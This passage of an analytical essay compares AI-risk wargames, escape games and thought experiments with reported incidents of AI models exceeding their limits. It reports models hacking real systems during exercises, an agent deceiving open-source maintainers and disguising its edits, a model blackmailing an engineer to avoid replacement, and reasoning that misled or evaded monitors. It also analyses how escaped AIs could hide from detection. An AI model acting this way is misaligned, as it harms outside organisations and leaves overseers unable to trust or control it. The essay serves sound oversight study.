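In the second exercise, the American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI's ethical limits already ruled out. The AI gained power mostly by advising people, and it exploited every disagreement among them. The participant doubted that real AI systems would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises. Here the AI player can announce an attempt to win over a minister and the referee can rule that it succeeds, whereas in the AI-box experiment the AI party has to find words that work on a particular person.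 The AI's persuasiveness is therefore an assumption of the exercise.

The referee also has to decide how many AIs there are. One critic of the same exercise expected a world with thousands or millions of AIs, each following its user's instructions, and thought a handful of factions left out too much. Kokotajlo replied that the game did include many minor AIs, but the five largest groups controlled roughly 90% of the world's compute. A referee who shared the critic's view could have run the same story with a much weaker leading AI.

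Moves that nobody makes are even harder to interpret. When a reader of AI 2027 suggested several strategies that might change the story, a member of the project replied that none had come up in its wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination, and agreed that they were plausible. That seems the right response, because players with a few minutes to think of a move will miss options that a government department would find in a month.

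### The Endgame

In 2026 the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix tested The Endgame, a shorter exercise of the same kind, with about 40 players in Berkeley. Teams represented AI companies, the American and Chinese governments, investors, the public and the AI. In each of three rounds, the teams declared their actions and Phoenix, as game master, decided the results. He had designed the exercise for a conference of AI executives and didn't plan to run it after the conference.

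The players weren't sure what the AI team represented. Some thought it was a superintelligence with its own goals, and others thought it was criminals using powerful models without their safeguards. The two threats call for different responses. Police can arrest criminals, and a company can withdraw the model they use, but neither step would do much about an AI that had already spread to other computers. If half the players were preparing for one threat and half for the other, we can't tell from their decisions how people would respond to either.

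Only the players' imagination, their sense of the role and the game master's ruling limited what a team could do in a round. A company could declare that it had released a new model without having the compute to train it. Players didn't know whether they could build chip factories in Texas, or whether they could also do something else in the same round. Intelligence Rising at least limits a team to two actions, so it has to choose what it cares about most, and its choices reveal much more than they would if it gave up nothing to make them.

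The team playing the public, by contrast, had so little to do that it spent two rounds complaining and then attempted something like a coup against the American government, which the game never resolved. An earlier draft had a European Union team, but Phoenix dropped it because its players were idle. The makers of Intelligence Rising found something similar in their early free-form games, where teams without advanced AI research or the power to regulate it hardly affected the outcome. Such groups may have little influence in reality too, or referees may find it easier to decide what happens when the United States bans a chip than when a million people stop work.

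The short running time made the referee's job harder. If most teams had three members, as several did, 40 people would form about 13 teams and take at least 39 actions over three rounds. If half of the roughly 90-minute exercise went on rulings, each action got about 70 seconds. One player who had also taken part in an AI Futures exercise felt they had learned about as much from this one in a quarter of the time. In both cases, though, they wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, rather than depend on a game master's hurried rulings.

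A game designer who played in the Berkeley test has planned a second version. Teams would need talent, compute, capital, infrastructure and manufacturing capacity before they could act. The AI players would start as spectators and gain abilities as the companies released better models, and nobody else would know exactly what those abilities were. The new design would remove some of the guesswork and put more of the designer's assumptions into rules that players can read and dispute before they start.

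### Running the same crisis again

Players have less to invent in the Day After AGI exercises run by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The exercises simulate a meeting of the most senior officials on the US National Security Council. According to RAND, someone playing the national security adviser runs the meeting, and the players receive a crisis, hear the options their staff have prepared, and recommend a response to the president. The exercise mainly produces a recommendation, so less depends on a referee's guess about whether it would have worked.

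*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one such crisis, called Robot Insurgency. Because the starting point was the same each time, differences between the groups come mainly from the people in them, which is hard to say of 43 games that each went in a different direction. But four runs is a small sample. Even if all four groups had recommended the same thing, the true share of such groups that would do so could be as low as 47%, since at that rate four in a row would still happen about one time in 20. The prepared options also influence what people choose. A committee that picks one of three plans has shown a preference among those plans, but might have thought of a fourth if it hadn't been given a list.

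In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play through the arrival of AGI and its effects on animals. Moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply kept overriding their efforts, and mass campaigning, one of the movement's standard tactics, struggled against political crackdowns. It is a guess that real governments would crack down in that way, but the players did rely on familiar methods under pressure, and they could act on that observation before any AGI exists.

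### A person in the AI's place

Adler admitted that an actual superintelligence would soon make better plans than any human player. As in the AI-box experiment, a win for the person playing the AI is therefore more informative than a win for the humans, if the referee ruled fairly.

Designers have tried to narrow the gap. Kokotajlo's stopped clock gives the players more time, and dividing the AI among several people lets more of them think about its moves. Someone discussing The Endgame suggested having a large online audience play the AI, since its members could work together and take in far more information than the players in the room. A crowd may well play the AI better than a single tired volunteer, but it is still limited to plans that humans can think of.

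Soon after The Treacherous Turn came out, a reader asked whether anyone had given GPT-4 the rules and had it play. Kokotajlo hadn't heard of anyone doing so and thought people should. Military planners have since used an AI player for a different purpose. *Playing the Adversary* (George Mason University, 2026) describes the NATO Arctic AI Wargame, in which an AI played the opposing side in a crisis. Human experts usually play that part, but they are expensive and hard to book, and they bring their own biases. The organisers wanted to know whether an AI could play an adversary realistically enough to help with planning.

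A current model could play the AI in a safety exercise in the same way. It would probably find moves that a tired volunteer misses, and it could play the same opening a hundred times, so it would be useful for testing the humans' plans. But its moves would be weak evidence of what that model, or a later one, would do without an assigned role, because it would be playing a misaligned AI on request and would have learned the role largely from what people have written about such AIs.

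## What a game can prove compared with a thought experiment

The main objection to learning about AI from games is that the designer writes the rules that produce the outcome, so the outcome reflects what the designer already believed. A referee who thinks governments are slow will usually rule that they respond too late. A programmer with the same opinion can write the delay into the code, so that every player faces a slow government. Players may change their minds, but the game gives them no way to check whether their new opinion is better than the old one.

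Thought experiments, like games, have authors, and philosophers have long argued about whether thought experiments give anyone knowledge. Understanding how invented outcomes mislead people helps in judging whether games do better or worse.

### Fictional evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) writes that when he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half the time they began by asking whether he meant something like The Terminator or The Matrix. They treated the fictional nuclear war in the Terminator films as a precedent rather than a prophecy, as if it had happened somewhere else and might happen here.

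Storytellers choose events that are exciting to watch. The essay quotes Bostrom's remark that a film in which humanity suddenly died out without warning wouldn't be much fun, although that may be much more probable than heroes repelling an invasion. Storytellers also have to choose a single possibility, down to which weapon a character carries through the door, while a forecaster can put 45% on one and 30% on another.

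Every assumption a game makes lowers the chance that its story will come true. Suppose an escape game starts with seven assumptions, including that the AI arises by accident, that nobody notices, and that it can earn money anonymously. If each had a 50% chance of being true, independently of the others, all seven would hold one time in 128. A player who considers only whether the AI would win from that starting point ignores the other 127 cases.

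Yudkowsky does give fiction some weight. In a discussion of whether brain-computer interfaces would make people much more intelligent, somebody cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel, an advanced traveller who didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about somebody who had never existed. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, possibly for reasons unrelated to any forecast. By the same reasoning, the Civilization mod is weak evidence of what its makers thought about AI in 2018.

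Games can avoid one of his complaints by using dice to produce many different futures, whereas a novel has only one. But someone still has to choose the odds, and a detection chance of 3.5% is as specific an assumption as a novelist's choice of weapon.

### Arguing through rules

Some designers want their beliefs to determine the outcome of a game. In *The Rhetoric of Video Games*, Bogost (2008) uses the term "procedural rhetoric" for making arguments through processes, as an orator does through words. The designer writes rules for how some part of the world works, and players discover the argument by seeing which actions succeed.

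In 2004 Bogost designed Take Back Illinois for the Republicans in the state's House of Representatives. One part is about medical malpractice. Illness spreads through a city, and the player sends patients to clinics, trying to raise public health to a target before the year ends. While the law allows large awards for non-economic damages, such as pain and suffering, insurance stays expensive and doctors tend to leave the state. The player can't win without lowering the maximum award, which was the Republican candidates' policy.

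Someone who plays this game for ten minutes may well understand the policy better than someone who has heard only a slogan. But Bogost wrote the rule that connects awards to departing doctors, and a player who thinks the connection is weak can't win by acting on that opinion. The Choice Before Us works the same way, with Tool AI in place of lower awards.

Bogost accepts that all games carry their creators' biases, but denies that this game brainwashes anybody. He thinks players come to understand a position and can then accept or reject it. He wants parents and teachers to help children play critically, much as they help them read novels. His defence depends on players noticing that a game takes a position, which is easier when a political party has paid for the game than when the position is a percentage in a file that few people open.

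*Philosophical Games* (Gualeni, 2022) distinguishes games that approach a philosophical theme rhetorically from games that approach it dialectically. Most games about AI risk seem closer to the rhetorical kind. A more dialectical game might let players set the disputed numbers and compare the results.

A one-sided game can still explain something if players separate its assumptions from what follows from them. If the rules make an unsafe AI end the world, a sceptic could fairly object that the game assumes its conclusion. The same game could still show why rival companies take more risk than they want to, because that follows from how they score against one another.

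### A model with one disputed number

A small invented model shows how much can depend on a single choice. An escaped AI can set up a hidden base for 100 units of money. The base earns 5 units a day until humans find it, and at the end of each day they find it with probability *d*. The base earns 5 on the first day for certain, on the second day with probability 1 − *d*, on the third with probability (1 − *d*)², and so on. Its expected earnings are therefore

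5 + 5(1 − *d*) + 5(1 − *d*)² + … = 5/*d*

On average, a base pays for itself if 5/*d* is more than 100, so *d* has to be below 5%. If the AI spends everything it earns on new bases, the number of bases rises by 5% a day and falls by *d*.

| Daily detection chance | Expected earnings per base | Average number of bases after a year, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 143 | About 22,900 |
| 5% | 100 | 100 |
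| 5.5% | 91 | About 16 |

The first and last chances are those of the two warehouses in Endgame: Singularity, so a designer could easily move from one to the other while balancing a game. Someone who plays the 3.5% version will probably conclude that humanity has to stop an AI before it escapes, while someone who plays the 5.5% version may conclude that escaped AIs eventually fail. Both players would have understood their game correctly without learning anything about the real value of *d*.

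A rule that seems unrelated to the lesson can also reverse it. Suppose beginners keep losing the 5.5% version, so the designer makes each new base impossible to find for its first 14 days. A base now earns 70 before anybody can find it, and 161 in all. The break-even point rises from 5% to nearly 17%, and the AI that used to die out now takes over.

### Why it helps to write the rules down

This model has only three numbers, so a critic can quickly find its weak point. Written in prose, the same belief might read, "An escaped AI would gather resources faster than people could find them." Many readers would accept that sentence without noticing that it depends on a threshold or asking whether we are above or below it.

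In *The Computational Philosophy*, Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2020) argue that programming a model helps philosophers notice their own unstated assumptions, even if the model never appears in the published work. They also list six uses of thought experiments and argue that simulations are sometimes better for all of them except prompting intuitions about right and wrong.

A thought experiment can leave out how a society would change. Kant asked his readers to imagine a world in which everyone breaks promises when it suits them, and concluded that nobody there would believe a promise. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman point out that readers have to skip the collapse and picture only the end. The paperclip story similarly jumps from one machine with a goal to a world without people. When Lantz turned it into a game, he had to decide how the AI would get money, processors and its supervisors' trust. He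 made up the answers, but critics can dispute each one.

People who disagree with a model can also change it and run it again. A critic of the invented model might say that humans would become more alert as the AI spread. If *d* is 1% plus a tenth of a percentage point for every base, growth stops at 40 bases, where *d* reaches 5%. If *d* starts from 2% instead, growth stops at 30, and from 4% it stops at 10. The size of the limit depends on made-up numbers, but there is a limit for any starting value below 5%. Anyone who still expects unlimited growth has to argue that something removes the limit, perhaps that the AI could move to bigger bases that earn more for the same risk.

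Players also find things that the designer missed. In Endgame: Singularity, the rules let Morkath buy many servers while nobody could find them, but it seems unlikely that anyone had planned this trick. In *Simulating Philosophy*, Schulzke (2013) calls video games executable thought experiments and regards carrying out the experiment as one of their main advantages over a story. Small problems can add up in ways that become obvious only through play. Games can also include luck, and they make the player bear some of the consequences of a decision.

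Schulzke's example is Spec Ops: The Line, in which American soldiers go to Dubai after a natural disaster and make things worse. He says the game draws attention to ways an intervention could go wrong, but can't provide evidence that interventions are likely to. A game about an escaped AI likewise can draw attention to ways an escape could go wrong, but can't provide evidence that one is likely to. He also warns that players who are invested in a character may judge its problems less fairly, which is a particular concern when the character is the AI.

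Writing rules down doesn't always make them easy to follow. Beisbart (2021) discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's argument that the link between a simulation's inputs and outputs is opaque, roughly because nobody can know all the steps in between. Di Paolo and colleagues (2000), in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, consider whether evolutionary simulations are a kind of thought experiment, and find it unclear exactly how people can use them as models. The rules of Endgame: Singularity are much simpler, but most players never read them. They get a feel for the danger without seeing the numbers that produce it, so they are not much better placed than a novel's readers.

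### Whether thought experiments give knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) identifies the central puzzle as how anyone can learn about reality just by thinking. Galileo seems to have done this when he refuted, without a physical experiment, the claim by Aristotle's followers that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. He imagined tying a musket ball to a cannonball. On their view, the pair should fall faster than the cannonball alone because it is heavier, but also more slowly because the lighter ball should hold the heavier one back. It can't do both, so the theory is wrong.

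The philosopher James Robert Brown argues in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* that a few thought experiments give people knowledge of nature beyond what they have observed. Norton (2002) replies in *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form, which rearrange what people already know and "perform no epistemic magic".

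Norton's view suggests a way to check the paperclip story, which is to write it out as an argument:

1. An AI wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else.
2. It can get its way even if people resist.
3. It can make more paperclips by using the matter that people consist of and depend on.
4. It will therefore use up that matter, and the people with it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who finds it absurd has to reject one of them. Many people reject the first, an objection Bostrom answered with the orthogonality thesis. The story supports his answer because its description of a brilliant machine with a stupid goal contains no contradiction, but it doesn't show how often such machines would arise.

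Other philosophers are more suspicious. Daniel Dennett calls thought experiments of this sort intuition pumps, and says people often misuse them. He demonstrates this by changing Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. In Jackson's version, Mary seems to learn something new when she first sees a red tomato, which suggests that the physical facts leave something out. In Dennett's version, which is also persuasive when read alone, Mary is shown a blue banana and says at once that somebody is tricking her, because she knows enough to recognise that the colour is wrong.

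Norton points out that when two thought experiments have contradictory outcomes, at least one must be wrong. It is easy to invent a rival to the paperclip maximizer, such as an AI that comes to understand people better than anyone ever has and cares about them as a result. Choosing the more vivid story would not settle which, if either, is right. Two coded games with different detection chances can both be correct, because each gives the right result for its own rules. The only question between them is which rules fit the world. In that sense, a coded game is harder to get wrong than a thought experiment, but it also proves less.

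Kathleen Wilkes objected that thought experiments about personal identity, such as stories about people who split like amoebas, often leave out the background a reader needs to judge them. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that more detail in the relevant places makes a thought experiment better. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning that details make a story less probable, which matters when the story is a forecast. One coherent case is enough to show that something is possible, and detail helps readers check that the case is coherent.

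### Four formats side by side

In an actual experiment, the world produces the result. Norton says that merely imagining an experiment leaves out the natural world, so it helps to ask what each of these formats draws on beyond what its author put in. A thought experiment can draw on what its readers already know. The AI-box experiment adds another person's mind, and a refereed role-play adds several. A coded game adds its players' choices, along with consequences of the rules that nobody had worked out.

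| Format | Who decides the outcome | Is the reasoning open to inspection? | Can people repeat it? | Claim it can support | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-box experiment | The Gatekeeper, after hearing the AI party | Only if both players publish the conversation | With new players, but nobody is a first-time Gatekeeper twice | Talk alone can sometimes win release from a person who meant to refuse | Other ways out, superhuman ability, the AI's motives |
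| Paperclip thought experiment | The author, subject to the reader's agreement | Yes, though some premises may be unstated | Anyone can go through it again or vary a premise | A very capable AI with a harmless-sounding goal could have a reason to destroy people | How likely such an AI is, and what people would do about it |
| Coded escape game | The code, chance and the player's choices | Yes, if the code is public | Yes, as often as anyone likes, with one number changed | Under these rules, certain strategies work this often | Whether the rules fit the world, and anything nobody programmed |
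| Refereed role-play | The players and the referee | Partly, through notes and debriefs | Only roughly, because the people and rulings change | People in these roles made these choices, some of which planners hadn't considered | Whether the rulings are realistic, and what real office-holders would do |

El Skaf and Stuart (2025), in *Scientific Models and Thought Experiments*, mention an argument that some thought experiments and computer models can serve the same function but justify their conclusions differently. Universal Paperclips and Bostrom's story fit that description. Either can introduce someone to the idea of a dangerous AI with a trivial goal, but a sceptic would check the story by examining its premises and the game by examining its code.

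### Getting out, staying out and wanting to

The AI-box experiment and the escape games test different parts of an AI's escape. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether an AI could win release through talk alone, so his protocol assumes that the box is otherwise secure. Escape games start after the box has failed, for whatever reason, and test whether the AI can hide and grow. A Gatekeeper's defeat therefore doesn't show how long a released AI would last, nor does winning Endgame: Singularity show how easily an AI could talk its way out.

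Both also assume that the AI wants to be free. The AI party tries to get out because the role requires it, and the player of Endgame: Singularity tries to survive because the game ends otherwise. Leaving aside AIs that people steal or release for their own reasons, the chance of a successful escape is the product of three chances: that the AI tries to get out, that it succeeds if it tries, and that it survives once out. Suppose someone plays both games and concludes that the second and third chances are 50% each. The chance of a successful escape is then 20% if the AI has an 80% chance of trying, but 0.25% if it has a 1% chance of trying. Playing more games would not help them choose between these estimates.

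The paperclip thought experiment is the only one of the four that includes a reason for the AI's motive, which is instrumental convergence. This reason applies only to an AI that has an open-ended goal and plans how to achieve it. We would have to observe real systems to learn whether any of them are like that.

Universal Paperclips can't provide that observation. Its players seek processors because Lantz made them useful, and would have ignored processors if pressing the button by hand had been the fastest way to make paperclips.

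In a fairer test, the designer wouldn't choose the goals. One person could build a game world, and someone who hadn't seen it could write twenty goals for players to pursue in it. If players sought extra computing power for eighteen of them, that would be some evidence that extra computing power is useful for most goals in a world like that one. But the evidence would come from people who had accepted a goal and were trying to win, and an AI's training might not give it a goal of that sort.

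## Oversight in the games and in real AI systems

In an escape game, the player wins by staying unnoticed long enough to grow. In 2025 and 2026, several real AI systems went beyond limits people had set, and the organisations running them published enough detail to check whether the games portray oversight accurately.

### Who knows the AI exists

The humans in Endgame: Singularity start at a huge disadvantage because they don't know there is an AI to look for. A real developer, by contrast, builds the system, tests it before release and stores records of what it writes and does.

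Anthropic relied on such records for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covers four incidents in which versions of its model Claude broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve a secret from a practice network. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

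Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search left out a set of transcripts that turned out to contain the fourth, so the company widened it to 481 million. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, or about one incident per 120 million transcripts.

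Anthropic knew where its models were and had a record of everything they did, but nobody had looked at the right part of that record. Whether a developer notices an incident may therefore depend more on what people think to search for than on how well the AI hides. Even in the wider search, Claude could have overlooked the kind of incident it is bad at recognising.

### What the AI is trying to do

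In Endgame: Singularity, the AI wants to survive. Anthropic found that the models in its four cases were instead trying to finish the exercise they had been given, and were reckless about the harm this might do. It found no attempt to conceal anything, no goal beyond the task and no cooperation between agents.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, a powerful model that Anthropic offers only to approved organisations. It published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to other copies of the model, and they judged 79% of it as a sign of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said the system was real for only about 1% of its actions.

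The other three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the situation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task eight times, which a person playing a fugitive AI in a game would not do.

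Systems that pursue a task can also respond to instructions. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder of which computers the exercise covered. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. A reminder would not affect the AI in Endgame: Singularity, which already knows what the humans want and has strong reasons to ignore it.

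The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, encountered a case that looks more like the games. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project in July 2026 and to deceive its maintainers. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task.

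This is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, because an agent with no apparent wish to survive still had a reason to hide. But models differ greatly in how readily they act on such reasons. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0–13%.

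A staged test in 2025 produced the closest match to the AIs' motive in the games. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that the model threatened to leak the engineer's private information in 84% of runs. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic now believes the behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer do it. Even if the company is right, that doesn't mean games played any part.

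Testers have also observed motives other than finishing a task. Anthropic has published case studies of models that went against a user's instructions to protect another model or to steer a human colleague. A designer who wanted a more realistic AI character could give it an ordinary job and see whether the player starts hiding things to get it done.

### How long it takes people to notice

Humans in Endgame: Singularity can't find any base during the first 23 days. Some real incidents took much longer to detect or report. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Fortune reported that the police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable".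 Anthropic found the January incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 in August. AISI noticed its agents' activity within about three days.

The longest of these delays would be very unlikely if real detection worked like the game's daily roll. A small warehouse with a 3.5% daily chance of discovery has a 12% chance of staying undiscovered for 60 days and less than a 0.1% chance of staying undiscovered for 200. The January incident went unnoticed for roughly 200 days because nobody was looking for it. A better model would keep a developer's chance of finding an old incident near zero until something prompts a search, then raise it sharply.

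Late detection also has different consequences. A hidden base in the game earns money every day, so each day of delay makes the AI stronger. Anthropic's runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work and had ended long before anybody found them. In the meantime, the affected organisations had no warning from Anthropic, which kept running similar exercises without knowing what was wrong with them.

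People can also limit the damage without finding the AI. The software library removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour, presumably without knowing what had made it. But in the game, humans can stop a base from working only by discovering it.

Stopping activity to avoid detection works well in Endgame: Singularity, but it would not have helped the January model. The transcript remained after the model's activity ended, and a search seven months later could still find it.

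### Ten separate discoveries or one

The game rolls for discovery separately for each base, and finding one doesn't lead the humans directly to the others. If an AI has ten bases, each with an independent 3.5% chance of discovery per day, the daily chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.965^10, or 30%.

Now suppose that the ten sites share something, such as a payment method, and that humans have a single 3.5% chance per day of spotting the link. The AI still loses 0.35 sites a day on average, but each day it loses either all ten or none. The AI does worse if humans have a separate chance of finding each site and any site they find leads them to the other nine.

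| | Independent discoveries | One clue that exposes all ten | Any site exposes the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing something on the first day | 30% | 3.5% | 30% |
| Average number of sites lost on the first day | 0.35 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Chance that at least one original site lasts 30 days | 98.5% | 34% | About 1 in 44,000 |

Spreading out across sites protects the AI in the first column, makes no difference to its chance of losing everything in the second, and makes a total loss more likely with each extra site in the third. Keeping a spare base, as players learn to do in Endgame: Singularity, would therefore be a mistake under the third column's conditions.

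Real cases so far are closer to shared detection. AISI ran its exercise 122 times with several models. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one system. Within about an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. They later identified 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. One alert was enough to stop and investigate every run because the runs shared an operator, a set of records and an off switch. Once investigators know the signs of an incident, they can also search every other transcript for them.

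These systems all ran on machines that their testers controlled. If an AI were spread across strangers' computers in several countries, the owners would keep separate records and might never compare them, so its risk would probably fall between the first and third columns. The independent rolls in Endgame: Singularity are more reasonable for that kind of AI than for the systems in these incidents.

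Overseers can also miss the same problem, in which case two provide little more protection than one. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from exercises built by the same partner, so one mistaken assumption about internet access affected all of them.

### Reading what a model writes and computes

Before they act, many current models write out their intermediate steps in a text called the chain of thought. Developers can read this text, or have another model read it, to look for plans that break the rules. They can also study the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. Humans in the escape games can do neither. The nearest equivalent is a rule Kokotajlo sketched for what became The Treacherous Turn, under which a player who says certain words aloud raises the alarm.

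Anthropic later tested how two of its existing monitors would have handled three of the incidents. One monitor checks each action just before the model takes it, and the other uses a second model to review transcripts afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions the live check would have blocked | What the later review would have flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions, or about 50% with the written reasoning removed |
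| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

Mythos 5's reasoning contained arguments that everything was simulated, and these misled the reviewing model. The internal research model's reasoning helped the reviewer, which would probably have missed the incident without it. This is a good reason to run both a monitor that reads the reasoning and one that doesn't, since each would have been useful where the other was weak. Anthropic says a newer monitor built to catch this kind of behaviour detects it reliably.

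AISI found a similar problem in a simulation. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked transcripts in which GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, had broken the rules. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't said how many transcripts this involved or why adding the reasoning made the monitor worse. AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots.

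Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so anyone who counted only the admitted ones would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic has made the same mistake more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which warns that later models could partly inherit the habit.

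In March 2026, there was still some reassuring evidence that models can't easily disguise their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests of whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

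That reassurance has weakened. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. According to thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a reason to, but it then does worse on hard tasks.

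Studying activations avoids relying on what the model writes, but researchers have found it hard to do well. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the same AI and got different results, and that attempts at practical uses such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has now shifted from trying to explain networks completely to working on tools that could improve safety within 18 months. Anthropic already uses some of these tools, which translate activations into text, in its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

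Anthropic used such tools on the Mythos 5 transcript. The results were weak evidence that the model sometimes overstated its confidence that the internet was simulated. One of the tools can produce made-up details and another only scores single words, so the investigators put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions.

This uncertainty would be hard to turn into a game rule. In Endgame: Singularity, a group of humans either finds one of the player's bases or doesn't. A game closer to real oversight would let the humans read the player's notes, some of them misleading, and make the player write fewer notes each time the humans punished an honest one.

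### What people do after a discovery

When humans find a base in Endgame: Singularity, they destroy it, and the AI carries on elsewhere. The developers in these incidents, by contrast, could stop the activity altogether. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. It notified the organisations affected and disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a monitor that blocks a forbidden action, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, after finding further unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

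Google also monitors Argon's reasoning and actions during a task and can stop it if the model exceeds its limits, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. A monitor like this acts before the damage is complete, whereas the humans in the game respond only after a base has been running for some time.

Developers can also change the AI, which the humans in an escape game never get to do. Anthropic built a simulated version of the failed exercise and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The real rates could be lower, because the program running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever the newer models did something harmful, they had first correctly described the environment as simulated.

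The humans in the game know at once what they have found, but Anthropic took six weeks to reach its present view. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that their targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased, and regretted making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had also written to the US Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, a position it later withdrew. An investigator who accepts Anthropic's first explanation may fix the network and leave the model unchanged.

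Developers also have to answer to outsiders. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation that will last at least eight weeks. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Endgame: Singularity has no such oversight because no company in the game is responsible for the AI. Of the games about running a lab, The Choice Before Us comes closest to real oversight, with regulators who can shut down a company that cheats.

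### What the games get right

Endgame: Singularity divides its humans into four groups, and each has to find the AI on its own. Real oversight is also divided, sometimes by choice. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that AISI was left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time, although similar American organisations received access. Only weeks earlier, AISI had reported what Mythos 5 did in its tests. Anthropic hasn't confirmed its reasons for withholding access. OpenAI let AISI see full reasoning but temporarily asked it to process that text only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective.

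The games are also accurate in showing that one discovery makes people more alert. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, describes how Anthropic searched its own records after its competitor OpenAI disclosed that an OpenAI test agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Attention spread more widely in this case than it does in Endgame: Singularity, where a group's suspicion rises only when that group finds a base. Nobody can say yet whether this attention will fade as suspicion does in the game.

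A capable system can exceed its limits before anyone notices, even when its overseers know it exists and are testing it. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The agents had been acting against real people and organisations for about three days before an alert came from general security monitoring, which was not designed to watch the test. The attack on the open-source project failed because a human maintainer refused to accept the code. AISI says that several cases were close calls that depended on somebody being vigilant, and that no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

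## Money, computing power and growth in the games and in reality

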